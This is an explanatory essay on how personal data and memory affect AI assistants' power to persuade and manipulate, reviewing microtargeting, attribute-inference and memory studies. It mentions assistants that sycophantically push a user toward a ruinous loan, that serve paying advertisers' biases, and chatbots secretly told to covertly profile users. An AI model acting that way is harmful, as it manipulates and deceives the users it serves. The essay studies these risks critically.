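# How Personal Data Affects the Power of AI Systems to Persuade and Manipulate

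## Persuasion, manipulation and targeting before chatbots

Personalized persuasion means adapting a message to facts about its recipient in order to change what that person believes, prefers or does. Political campaigns and advertisers have used databases to do this since at least the early 2000s. AI assistants, the chat programs that spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, were new in that they could hold a great deal of information about one user and write for that user alone. They run on large language models, which learn patterns from hundreds of billions of words of text and use them to produce replies. Experiments are needed to determine whether personal information makes these programs more persuasive, and by how much. Many of the terms and methods used in this research, and some of its mistakes, come from advertising research that predates chatbots.

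Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether to take out a £5,000 loan. From earlier conversations, the assistant has stored the balances on two credit cards, a missed rent payment and several late-night messages about money worries. This raises the questions of what information the assistant holds or has inferred and how accurate it is, whether that information makes its advice more persuasive than the advice it would give a stranger, and whose aims the advice serves. The answers depend on each other less than one might expect. A full and correct profile may not make the assistant any more convincing. Even if it makes the assistant much more convincing, the assistant may use that advantage to talk the user out of a ruinous loan.

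A push towards the loan could come from the assistant itself, if post-training (the training that shapes how a model converses after it has learned from general text) has unintentionally left it with a tendency to agree with whatever a worried user seems to want. It could also come from the company that runs the assistant and earns more when users stay or buy, or from an outside party, such as a lender that pays for recommendations or a fraudster who feeds stolen data to a model. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, distinguish misuse, where people deliberately use a model to do harm, from misalignment, where what a model has learned leads to harm that its user doesn't intend. The company's case fits neither category neatly, since a firm can set out only to raise revenue and still train an assistant that hurts people. Jones and Bergen worry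 in particular about assistants that are funded by advertising, as search engines have been, and whose owners sell control over the assistants' biases to the highest bidder.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion, broadly, is changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. Jones and Bergen add that the target must be able, at least in principle, to resist, which excludes coercion. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of experiments, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) count only intentional attempts. That condition is hard to apply to language models because researchers disagree on whether they intend anything. A definition based on effect is more useful for assistants, since a borrower persuaded to sign a bad contract is no better off if the model did not intend to persuade them.

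Manipulation is influence that works by exploiting a person's emotional or cognitive weaknesses, or by hiding its aim, instead of by giving reasons. This definition combines ideas that philosophers have mostly defended separately. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) reviews the rival accounts and finds counterexamples to nearly all of them.

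On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is a subliminal advertisement that changes what people buy without their thinking about it (real ones almost certainly do not work that well). Taken literally, this account is too narrow, since people subjected to guilt trips and peer pressure still think, though badly. If "bypassing reason" covers every non-rational influence, the account is far too broad, since it includes graphic pictures of what smoking does. Moti Gorin has proposed a weaker version, in which the manipulator's influence deliberately fails to track reasons. On this version, tailoring may or may not be manipulative. If the assistant uses the user's card balances to work out that the loan would cost less in interest, it has used personal data to give the user a reason. If it uses the late-night messages and adds a countdown to the offer at one in the morning,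 the countdown puts the same pressure on the user whether the loan is good or bad.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum instead define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily discover. If an assistant lists fixed-rate loans first and explains that it did so because the user worries about missed payments, it is persuading openly. On this account, the same list would be manipulation if the assistant concealed the reason for the order, even though every fact in it is true and the tailoring is just as accurate. But a good deal of manipulation happens openly, as when a teenager nags for a new phone, and the definition leaves it out.

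Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that a manipulator deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. Personal data looks most dangerous under this account, because a detailed profile will often include a person's weaknesses. But anyone who wants to protect a person from a weakness also has to know about it. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) notes that an advertiser could find highly neurotic people with early signs of depression and send them self-help literature, or find people with traits associated with pathological gambling and send them advertisements for an online casino.

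So the accuracy of a profile does not determine whether its use is manipulative, and some cases are hard to classify under any account of manipulation. Jones and Bergen mention the selective use of facts, where each statement is true and the persuasion comes from which ones are chosen. Many experimenters do not try to separate manipulation from persuasion and measure how far opinions moved. Some also count manipulative tactics in the transcripts. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind study that did this.

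### How researchers measure an effect

The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in average opinion or behaviour between people who received it and a control group who did not. Researchers assign people to the groups at random because, with enough participants, this makes the groups alike in everything except the message. They usually report results in percentage points. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, summarized by Noels and colleagues, a single message from a language model moved attitudes on policy by about 6 points relative to the control group. This is an average, so everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people may have moved a lot.

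Advertising studies, in which very few viewers buy anything, often report odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. Suppose an appeal raises support for a policy from 50% to 60%. The odds go from 1 to 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5 and the effect is 10 percentage points. Now suppose an advertisement raises purchases from 10 to 15 per 100,000 viewers. The odds ratio is again 1.5, but the effect is only 0.005 percentage points.

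The choice of outcome matters as much as the unit. Noels and colleagues separate direct outcomes, such as a changed attitude or a purchase, from proxies, such as how persuasive people judge a text to be. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, for instance, used British participants' ratings of how persuasive ads were on a five-point scale. The paper defends this measure with a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation accounts for about a sixth of the variation, so the ratings are informative but no substitute for measuring attitudes. They are even less direct evidence of behaviour. In another study in the survey by Noels and colleagues, Doudkin and colleagues compared chatbots with fixed text for encouraging greener habits and found no significant change in self-reported behaviour with either.

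The gain from personalization is the effect of a tailored message minus the effect of the best generic message, meaning one written without information about the recipient. If a model's tailored message moves opinion by 9 points and the best generic one moves it by 7, the personal data has added 2 points. Comparing the model with a human persuader cannot isolate this gain. If the person's arguments move opinion by 6 points, the model's 3-point lead combines the value of the data with every other difference between the two, such as fluency and the facts each can draw on.

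### From voter files to Facebook Likes

Before social media, American political strategists bought customer records from loyalty programmes, subscription lists and car dealers, joined them to voter records and looked for purchases that correlated with party preference (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024, *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*). Some observers partly credit this method for George W. Bush's re-election in 2004. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign added extensive surveys to predict which conversation script would work on which voter. This practice is called microtargeting, in which an outside persuader, such as a campaign or an advertiser, uses data about recipients to personalize its messages.

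Facebook let advertisers select people by age, neighbourhood or any of more than 50,000 interests. They could also upload a list of named individuals, or target other people who resembled those on the list. Many of the inferences behind the interest categories were wrong, but this made little difference to targeting. For example, Facebook associated an interest in the 1985 film *The Breakfast Club* mainly with Black users. Sapiezynski and colleagues think this was probably because its system confused the film with a radio show of the same name. Advertisers could still use the category to reach or avoid Black users.

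Psychologists meanwhile asked whether the same traces reveal personality. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel reported in 2013 that digital records of behaviour predict private traits, and in 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared computer judgments of personality with human ones. The best-known result, as *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* restates it, is that an algorithm with 300 of a user's Facebook Likes can infer that user's personality more accurately than a spouse can. Most such algorithms learn from questionnaires that users fill in about themselves, so accuracy here means agreement with users' own descriptions and, as Matz and colleagues point out, keeps some of the faults of self-report. Judging someone's personality correctly also does not by itself influence them.

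Matz and colleagues addressed that missing step with three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. They took personality data from myPersonality, a Facebook app whose users completed psychometric tests between 2007 and 2012. For each Facebook page, the researchers computed the average extraversion of the people who had liked it. Liking "Stargate" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. They then had Facebook show ads to people associated with at least one such Like, without handling those people's data themselves. For the first campaign, run for a British beauty retailer, designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts. The researchers showed both sets to both audiences, all of them women aged 18 to 40. The following figures are calculated from the purchase counts in the paper.

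| Purchases per 100,000 women reached | Introverted audience | Extraverted audience |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted ads | 15.9 | 11.4 |
| Extraverted ads | 8.1 | 14.4 |

Women who saw matching ads were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw mismatched ones, but no more likely to click. About 15 per 100,000 bought after seeing matching ads, compared with 10 per 100,000 after mismatched ads, a difference of 0.005 percentage points. This difference was small but still worth money. Profit was about four times the advertising spend for both sets of matched ads, and about three times and two times for the two mismatched sets.

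The comparison with mismatched ads, however, overstates the benefit of tailoring. A retailer with no personality data could have shown everyone the introverted ads, which did better overall, and sold to about 13.6 women in 100,000. Compared with that, matching adds roughly 1.5 purchases per 100,000 rather than 5, and the advantage of the matched ads among extraverts rests on 117 purchases against 90. Tappin and colleagues later included a comparison with the single best message in their 2023 study of political microtargeting.

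The other two campaigns are no easier to interpret. An ad for a crossword app produced 1.31 times as many installs when it matched people's openness to experience (a taste for novelty over convention), but the effect was statistically significant only among people low in openness. The other campaign advertised a puzzle game to a mostly introverted audience. A gentler text about winding down after a hard day raised the install rate to 0.37%, from 0.32% with the company's standard ad. Both texts went to the same audience, so the gentler one may simply have been a better ad, whatever the reader's personality. Matz and colleagues present supplementary analyses to argue that this was not the whole explanation.

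A more basic objection is that Facebook did not assign users to ads at random. Within the audience that an advertiser specifies, its delivery system picks the people who seem most likely to do what the advertiser is paying for, and it can pick differently for each ad. A difference in sales may therefore reflect who saw each ad rather than what it said. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) demonstrates this "divergent delivery" in a live campaign and warns that even the platforms' own tests of one ad against another do not support causal conclusions as a randomized experiment would. Matz and her co-authors, in their *Reply to Eckles et al*, agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but thought it unlikely that they explained these results. Their doubt is reasonable, because an algorithm that merely favoured one ad would not make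 each ad do better with its own audience. But an algorithm that separately sought the most likely buyers for each pairing of ad and audience might, and the purchase counts alone cannot rule that out. The campaigns are fair evidence that matching can shift rare purchases a little, but they give only a weak indication of the size of the effect.

By 2018 the technique was also famous because of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. That year a whistleblower said that the firm had collected large amounts of data on unsuspecting Facebook users, built psychological profiles from it and made ads to exploit each person's susceptibilities. Kosinski, who had pioneered many of the techniques, never worked for the firm, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he taught.

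Trump's campaign relied heavily on Facebook's ordinary targeting tools, and Sapiezynski and colleagues cite up to 175,000 variants of the same ad in a day. The whistleblower's account concerns the firm's data, its profiles and what it meant to do with them. A witness to the firm's methods could not establish that the resulting ads changed votes, because that would take a control group of comparable voters who did not see the ads. One press report claimed that a 2016 campaign had used the psychological profiles of millions of citizens to keep them from voting, but Matz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the truth of this report was uncertain. Their own experiments advertised cosmetics, a crossword app and a puzzle game, and did not measure voting.

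## How an assistant comes to know its user

A language model can use information about a particular user only if that information is in its context, the text that the assistant's software passes to the model for each reply. The context includes the conversation so far, but the model itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Persistent memory is additional software that saves text about the user and copies some of it into the context of later conversations. The facts and inferences that a system holds about a person are called a user profile.

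Suppose the user who asked about a £5,000 loan had sent the assistant three messages earlier in the spring. The table shows what each one states, what a model could infer from it, and the note a memory system might save.

| Message | Stated | Inferred | Saved note |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks for help with a CV for a scheduling job at a haulage firm, because her warehouse contract ends in June | Her work, the end of her contract | Lives in Britain; probably a man | "User's warehouse contract ends in June." |
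| She asks which credit card to pay off first: £2,300 at 29% interest or £1,100 at 22% | Both debts and their rates | Modest income, few savings | "User owes £3,400 on two credit cards." |
| At 1:20 in the morning, she asks for a short letter to her landlord about a missed rent payment and adds that she can't sleep | The missed rent, a sleepless night | Rents her home; worries about money | "User missed a rent payment and is anxious about money." |

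The software supplied the time of the third message, which she may not have thought of as information about herself. Two entries are also doubtful. The model wrongly inferred her gender from her work, and the last note describes one bad night as if it were typical of her. Studies of real users have found both kinds of error.

### What users state and what models infer from it

People tell assistants a great deal, mostly in passing. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They used a language model to classify 1.24 million messages, and it flagged 34.5% as containing personal information. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, and 12% mood or personality. Only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3%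 a gender. The borrower's messages are typical in this way. She never describes herself, but she can't get help with the letter without mentioning the rent.

Models can also infer things that a user has not stated. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes of each user, including age, sex, location and income. In one illustrative comment, a commuter complains about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes tested, and one of its first three was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and worst on education (68%) and income (63%). After a commercial anonymizing tool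 deleted place names from the comments, GPT-4 still located about 55% of the writers, down from 86%.

These percentages show how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader about facts that the text gave away. The researchers picked forums where people tend to reveal personal details. They had no survey answers from the users, so they read the comments themselves, wrote down the attributes they could find and tested the models on the ones they felt reasonably certain about. Because this left out people whose comments gave nothing away, the results do not mean that GPT-4 could discover 85% of such facts about anyone who posts on Reddit.

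Zaman and Garimella had more reliable data to check predictions against, because 1,057 of their users had reported their own age, gender and country. They removed messages that openly stated things such as age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to predict age, gender and country from the remaining messages. They scored the predictions for each group using F1. For women, for example, precision *P* is the share of the model's "woman" guesses that are correct, recall *R* is the share of actual women it finds, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This prevents a model from scoring well by guessing "woman" for everybody. Averaged across groups and weighted by group size, F1 was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, respectively.

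A model can learn a fair amount about a user from material that looks impersonal, some of it quickly. For the typical user, the first 5% of the history was enough for a correct and stable guess at gender or country. Some of these guesses took little inference, since the Brazilians were mostly identifiable by their use of Portuguese. Guesses at age took much more of the history and were much less reliable.

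The model's written explanations showed a pattern in its errors. It repeatedly treated technical topics as a sign of a man, technical skill or fluent English as a sign of a Westerner, and current interests as a sign of youth. It recognized only half of the women as women, placed about half of the Pakistanis in other countries, often the United States or Britain, and correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. An advertiser that sorts millions of people can tolerate many wrong labels, as Facebook's *Breakfast Club* category showed, but an assistant writes for one person, so a 50-year-old woman who programs for a living may get advice written for a young man every time.

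Other studies of Reddit support this finding, but how accurate a full profile would be remains unclear. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even simple statistical classifiers could often beat a naive guess at a commenter's personality type, country or gender, though the results varied considerably by forum and trait. The GPT-4-based system in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) produced an average of 86 attributes per user, but that number doesn't show how accurate the attributes were.

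### Personality is harder to read

Much of the worry about personalized persuasion concerns personality, and here the evidence is weaker. Psychologists usually describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 Facebook status updates from each of 1,000 users of the myPersonality app, the same source that Matz and colleagues used for their advertising campaigns. The models' scores correlated with the users' own questionnaire scores at an average of *r* = 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 8%.

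People don't do much better. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had filled in a short questionnaire about them, and the friends' ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.30. Part of the difficulty may be that what a person writes, and even their friends' experience of them, only loosely matches how they describe themselves.

Status updates are also written for an audience, whereas people often go to an assistant to get something done. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a GPT-4 chatbot that had randomly assigned instructions. GPT-4 then scored the users' personalities from the transcripts. The average correlation with users' own scores was 0.12 when the chatbot was told to act as an ordinary helpful assistant, 0.22 when it was told to get to know the user, and 0.44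 when it was told to assess the user's personality covertly. Users who were covertly assessed found the conversation about as natural and pleasant as those whose chatbot was told to get to know them.

The jump from 0.12 to 0.44 matters most for influence, because a company decides what instructions its assistant gets. An assistant that asks the right questions learns a moderate amount about personality in about 20 minutes, while one that only answers questions learns little in 15 messages, though it might learn more in a year. Staab and colleagues tested a similar tactic for demographic facts by secretly instructing a GPT-4 chatbot to find out its conversation partner's age, sex and place of residence. It was right 59% of the time. However, the partners were also copies of GPT-4, playing invented people and instructed not to reveal these facts, so the result is weak evidence of how guarded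 a person would be.

The most discouraging result for profiling comes from *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), which tested three models on transcripts of interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. No model's scores reached a correlation of 0.30 with the participants' own answers on any trait, and agreement was close to chance. Some of this may be due to the questionnaire, which had only ten items for five traits and so measured each one roughly. But the models' scores hardly changed when the researchers ran the test again, so a company that checked only for consistency could repeatedly get the same wrong profile of a person and think it was sound.

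All of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones. I expect the newer models to be better at inferring demographic facts, which depends on noticing clues like the hook turn. The text may reveal too little about personality for a stronger model to help as much there.

### What connected accounts add

An assistant may also draw on sources outside the chat. Users can upload files, and some assistants can read a user's email, calendar or search history if the user connects them. Software can also pass on a phone's location or a watch's readings. All of this enters the model's context.

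Zaman and Garimella's data gives an idea of how useful such sources are, because 212 of their Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories, and the model made its predictions from each record separately.

| F1 score | ChatGPT history | Google searches | YouTube searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
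| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Conversations were the best source for predicting age, education and politics, which tend to come out when people explain themselves, while searches were best for gender, religion and income. The differences were mostly small, and the group was small and heavily male (174 men and 38 women). No single source was best for everything, so an assistant with access to several could use each to fill gaps in the others. Voting preference, which a political campaign would presumably care about most, was the hardest attribute to predict from every source except Google searches, where age was slightly harder.

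### What the software writes down

Most of what a user types never reaches long-term memory. Until recently, ChatGPT's memory consisted largely of short notes that the model saved by calling a tool named "bio". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 users in the United States and Europe. Even in conversations that produced notes, only about one message in eleven triggered one.

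The model made nearly all of these selections by itself. Dash and colleagues found that only 4% of the notes followed an explicit request to remember something. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that over 95% of notes in the four-country collection of ChatGPT histories were unprompted. Both teams searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased in other ways, but these are unlikely to explain more than a small part of the gap between prompted and unprompted notes.

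The notes contain more information that would help a persuader than basic demographic facts. Dash and colleagues classed 52% of them as psychological because they recorded a desire, intention, emotion, belief or other state of mind. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological notes and emotions in 14%. One note recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions, and another a user's loneliness despite having friends and family. A third recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors. This third note would be more useful than a personality score to anyone who wanted to influence that user, because it shows that the user has few other places to get a second opinion.

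The notes were also more accurate than the personality scores because most of them involved little inference. Dash and colleagues used another model as a judge and found that 77% of notes repeated or paraphrased something the user had written and 14% followed logically from it. The remaining 9% had weak support or none. For example, a user who asked for "bands like Nirvana" got the note "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true but goes beyond the request. The real error rate may be lower than 9%, because some notes that seemed baseless came from uploaded files the judge could not see.

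A note that repeats a user's words accurately can still mislead later if it leaves out the circumstances. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's memory of health information tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. Dash and colleagues interpret their own data more favourably, as evidence that memory favours lasting goals over passing moods. The two findings are compatible, because a system that favours lasting facts may word a temporary one as if it were lasting, as happened with the borrower's sleepless night. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information such as health details unless the user asked, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the notes of 35% of participants.

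### How saved information gets into an answer

There are two common ways to bring saved information back. The simpler one puts all of it in the context at the start of every chat. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as joining the list of saved statements and the user's question into a single text, which the model answers as it would any other. According to the paper, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all keep user preferences and past interactions across chats, and they usually work in this way. The evidence that they use this method is partly indirect, since it comes from people who got the assistants to reveal their hidden instructions. ChatGPT could save a note after any message, while Claude took its notes from a conversation after it had ended.

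OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT learns about its users. In a 2026 announcement quoted by Zaman and Hoque, the company describes "dreaming", a background process that combines many conversations into an up-to-date picture of the user. The notes in both audits came from the older tool, so their error rates may not apply to the new system. The new process could correct a hasty note about one bad night, or it could find three bad nights in a year and reinforce the description.

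The other design searches past conversations for whatever seems relevant to the current question. Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025) built a research prototype of this kind, described in *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents*. After each exchange, a model summarizes the conversation. The software converts the summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the user asks something new, the software finds the stored summaries whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the context, along with other memories linked to them. The prototype also keeps a separate profile, which starts as a form with empty headings such as age, interests, personality traits and preferred tone. A model fills in the form and revises it as the conversations go on. An assistant can therefore combine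 the two designs, with a short profile that is always in the context and a larger archive that the software searches.

The choice of design affects what the assistant tells the borrower when she asks about the loan. Suppose the lender offers £5,000 over three years at 14%. With the full list in its context, the assistant can point out that 14% is well below the rate on either card, that £3,400 would clear both, and that repayments of about £170 a month would continue long after her contract ends in June. A search for text similar to "loan" would probably find the card debts and the missed rent, but it could easily miss the contract, which came up in a conversation about a CV. The assistant would then leave out the best reason for caution. Westhäußer and colleagues added topic tags and links between memories to make such misses less likely.

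The full list has the opposite fault, because it includes facts that are irrelevant. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models saved facts along with questions to which most of those facts were irrelevant. For the median model, irrelevant facts distorted the answer to 53% of the questions in at least one of three attempts. Ordinary users would see this far less often, since the researchers had selected combinations that caused failures. But the test shows that a model may use a fact merely because it is in the context. The note about the borrower's anxiety has no bearing on whether 14% is a good rate, but it would still be in the context, and its presence alone could lead the assistant to dwell on how well she would sleep once the money arrived.

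## How much tailoring can add in theory

A profile makes an assistant more persuasive only if it leads the assistant to say something that works better on that user than what it would have said to a stranger. To see how large the improvement could be, let *t*(*m*, *x*) be the persuasive effect of message *m* on a person of type *x*, where a type is any set of traits that affects how people respond. A persuader who knows everyone's type, and how each type responds, can send each person the message with the largest effect. A persuader who knows nothing about the recipients does best by sending everyone the message with the largest average effect. The gain from personalization is the difference between the two results:

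gain = average over *x* of [max over *m* of *t*(*m*, *x*)] − max over *m* of [average over *x* of *t*(*m*, *x*)]

Here "max over *m*" means the largest value that any available message achieves. The gain can't be negative, because the informed persuader can still send everyone the generic message. It is zero if one message is best for everyone.

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size, and a persuader has two messages that move opinion by the following amounts, in percentage points.

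| | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Message B | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| The better message for each group | 10 | 9 | 9.5 |

The best generic message is A, which averages 8 points. Perfect tailoring averages 9.5, so the gain is 1.5 points. The gain would look larger against a weaker baseline. A persuader who chose between A and B at random would average 7.5 points, and one who sent each group the wrong message, as Matz and colleagues did for their comparison, would average 5.5. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, trained a model to pick one of five anti-Biden ads for each viewer and compared its picks with random ones. Any advantage over random picks includes the benefit of avoiding the weaker ads, which requires no personal data.

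Suppose the persuader no longer knows who belongs to which group, but has a profile that puts each person in the right group with probability *q*. People in the first group then get A with probability *q* and B otherwise, and move by 10*q* + 5(1 − *q*) points on average. People in the second group move by 9*q* + 6(1 − *q*). The average of the two is 5.5 + 4*q*, which exceeds the 8 points from giving everyone A only when *q* is above 0.625. A profile that is right 80% of the time yields 8.7 points, a gain of 0.7 out of a possible 1.5. One that is right 60% of the time yields 7.9 points, slightly less than using no profile.

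A persuader who knew that the profile was only 60% reliable would ignore it, send everyone A and lose nothing. An assistant usually doesn't know how reliable the notes in its context are. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models sometimes use saved facts that are irrelevant to the question, so an assistant could well trust a profile it should ignore.

Personal data can therefore add something only if people differ in which message works best on them, the data reveal those differences, and the persuader has messages that exploit them. It isn't enough for some people to respond more strongly than others to the same message. If B moved the second group by 5 points instead of 9, the first group would still respond more strongly to A than the second does, but A would be the best message for both and tailoring would add nothing.

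Language models make it easier to have a suitable message for every type of person, because they can write new ones at almost no cost. But a larger stock of messages is also more likely to contain a good generic one. If the persuader found a message C that moved both groups by 9 points, tailoring would still average 9.5, but its gain over the best generic message would shrink from 1.5 points to 0.5.

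Campaigns already search for such messages. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. Testing is useful because campaigners are bad at guessing which ads will work. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that young, highly political staff mistake what works on them for what works on swing voters. He also argues that ads differ in effectiveness by far more than personalization adds.

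### Whether people differ enough

Much of the evidence that people respond alike comes from the political scientist Alexander Coppock. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned a representative sample to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked about the candidates. On average, an ad moved opinion of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

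Democrats did respond more to pro-Democratic ads than to pro-Republican ones, but a campaign can't exploit this, since Hillary Clinton's staff would gain nothing by sending Republicans an ad for Donald Trump. Coppock and his co-authors conclude that campaigns should think carefully before paying for expensive tailoring. But they had no data on personality, moral values or interest in politics, which a detailed profile might capture.

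In a draft of the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) claims more broadly that people of all kinds respond to facts and arguments in the same direction and by about the same amount. In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul in favour of a 14.5% flat income tax, and then all participants rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited online, the article moved Republicans by 1.13 points and Democrats by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it moved Republicans by 0.52 points and Democrats by 0.29.

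The strong form of Coppock's hypothesis is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone. Personalization would then add nothing, but Coppock himself calls this form trivially easy to refute. The weak form is that messages don't backfire, meaning that no message moves some people in the intended direction and others away from it. Tailoring could still add a lot if the weak form is true. In the worked example, all the effects are positive and tailoring adds 1.5 points. The flat-tax article moved Republicans about twice as far as Democrats, but an experiment with one message can't show whether a campaign should have sent Democrats something else, because that depends on how they would have responded to a different article.

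Coppock also makes an exception for group cues, which are statements about who supports a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually makes Republican voters more likely to support it and Democrats less likely. An assistant that knew only a user's party could mention the endorsement to a Republican and leave it out for a Democrat, which would take no skill in argument.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence of a real gain in *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, which compares tailored ads with the best generic one. They first showed video ads about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 Americans, with a control group that received only basic information about the policy. They used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then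 randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to see the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, an ad the model picked, or no ad.

Ads chosen to suit a single trait, such as party affiliation, were up to 70% more persuasive than the best generic ad, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The advantage varied considerably between the two policies tested and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

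This conflicts with Coppock's findings less than it seems, because 70% of a small effect is still small. The 2016 experiments also don't rule out differences that are large relative to an ad's average effect. The estimated gap between Democrats' and Republicans' responses was 0.035 points on the five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07, so the true gap could be twice that average. Coppock reports that persuasive effects typically shrink to between a third and a half of their original size within ten days. If the gain from tailoring fades at the same rate, 1.5 points would become 0.5 to 0.75.

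Tappin and colleagues also tried choosing ads on up to four traits at once, but this worked no better than using one. The additional traits may not have affected which ad worked best, or the model may have had too little data to show it. Four traits with two values each divide people into 16 types, and the model needs an estimate of every ad's effect on each type. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that estimating these effects is harder in politics than in commerce, because a seller learns who bought the product while a campaign rarely learns whose mind it changed. An AI assistant that recommends a loan and can see whether the user applies gets the same kind of feedback as a seller.

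More data did help in *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, which estimated how well various messages steered people towards efficient light bulbs. Tailoring messages to the ten most informative facts about each person brought the average energy intensity of the chosen bulbs to 1.86, compared with 1.87 for the best single message. With twenty facts, the figures were 1.84 and 1.88.

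Tailoring can also make messages less persuasive. Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025), in *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, found that mass appeals for climate policy were clearly more persuasive than messages tailored to each individual, which could even put people off. If a system correctly predicts which message will best persuade each person, and the generic message is one of its options, tailoring should do at least as well as sending everyone the generic message. So either the predictions about individuals were wrong, or the mass appeals were better than anything the tailoring system could assemble.

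### Predicting what will persuade one person

To choose the right message for someone, a persuader has to predict how that person will respond. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models can do this, using records from a defunct debating website whose users had voted on debates and stated which side they agreed with before and after. Given a debate on abortion, gay marriage or the death penalty, along with a voter's demographics and views on other issues, the models had to predict whether the voter would end up for, against or undecided. GPT-4 was right 44% of the time and crowdworkers 40%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

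Even the 44% may have little to do with persuasion. GPT-4 was right about 43% of the time when predicting the same voters' opinions before the debate, so it may mostly have been guessing what sort of person supports the death penalty. A conventional statistical classifier, trained on other voters' answers, predicted those earlier opinions with 58% accuracy. The profiles therefore contained useful information that the language models missed, and stronger models may extract more of it. GPT-4 did better when it only had to judge which side most voters would find more convincing. It was right in about 60% of a larger set of political debates, roughly as often as an individual voter agreed with the majority.

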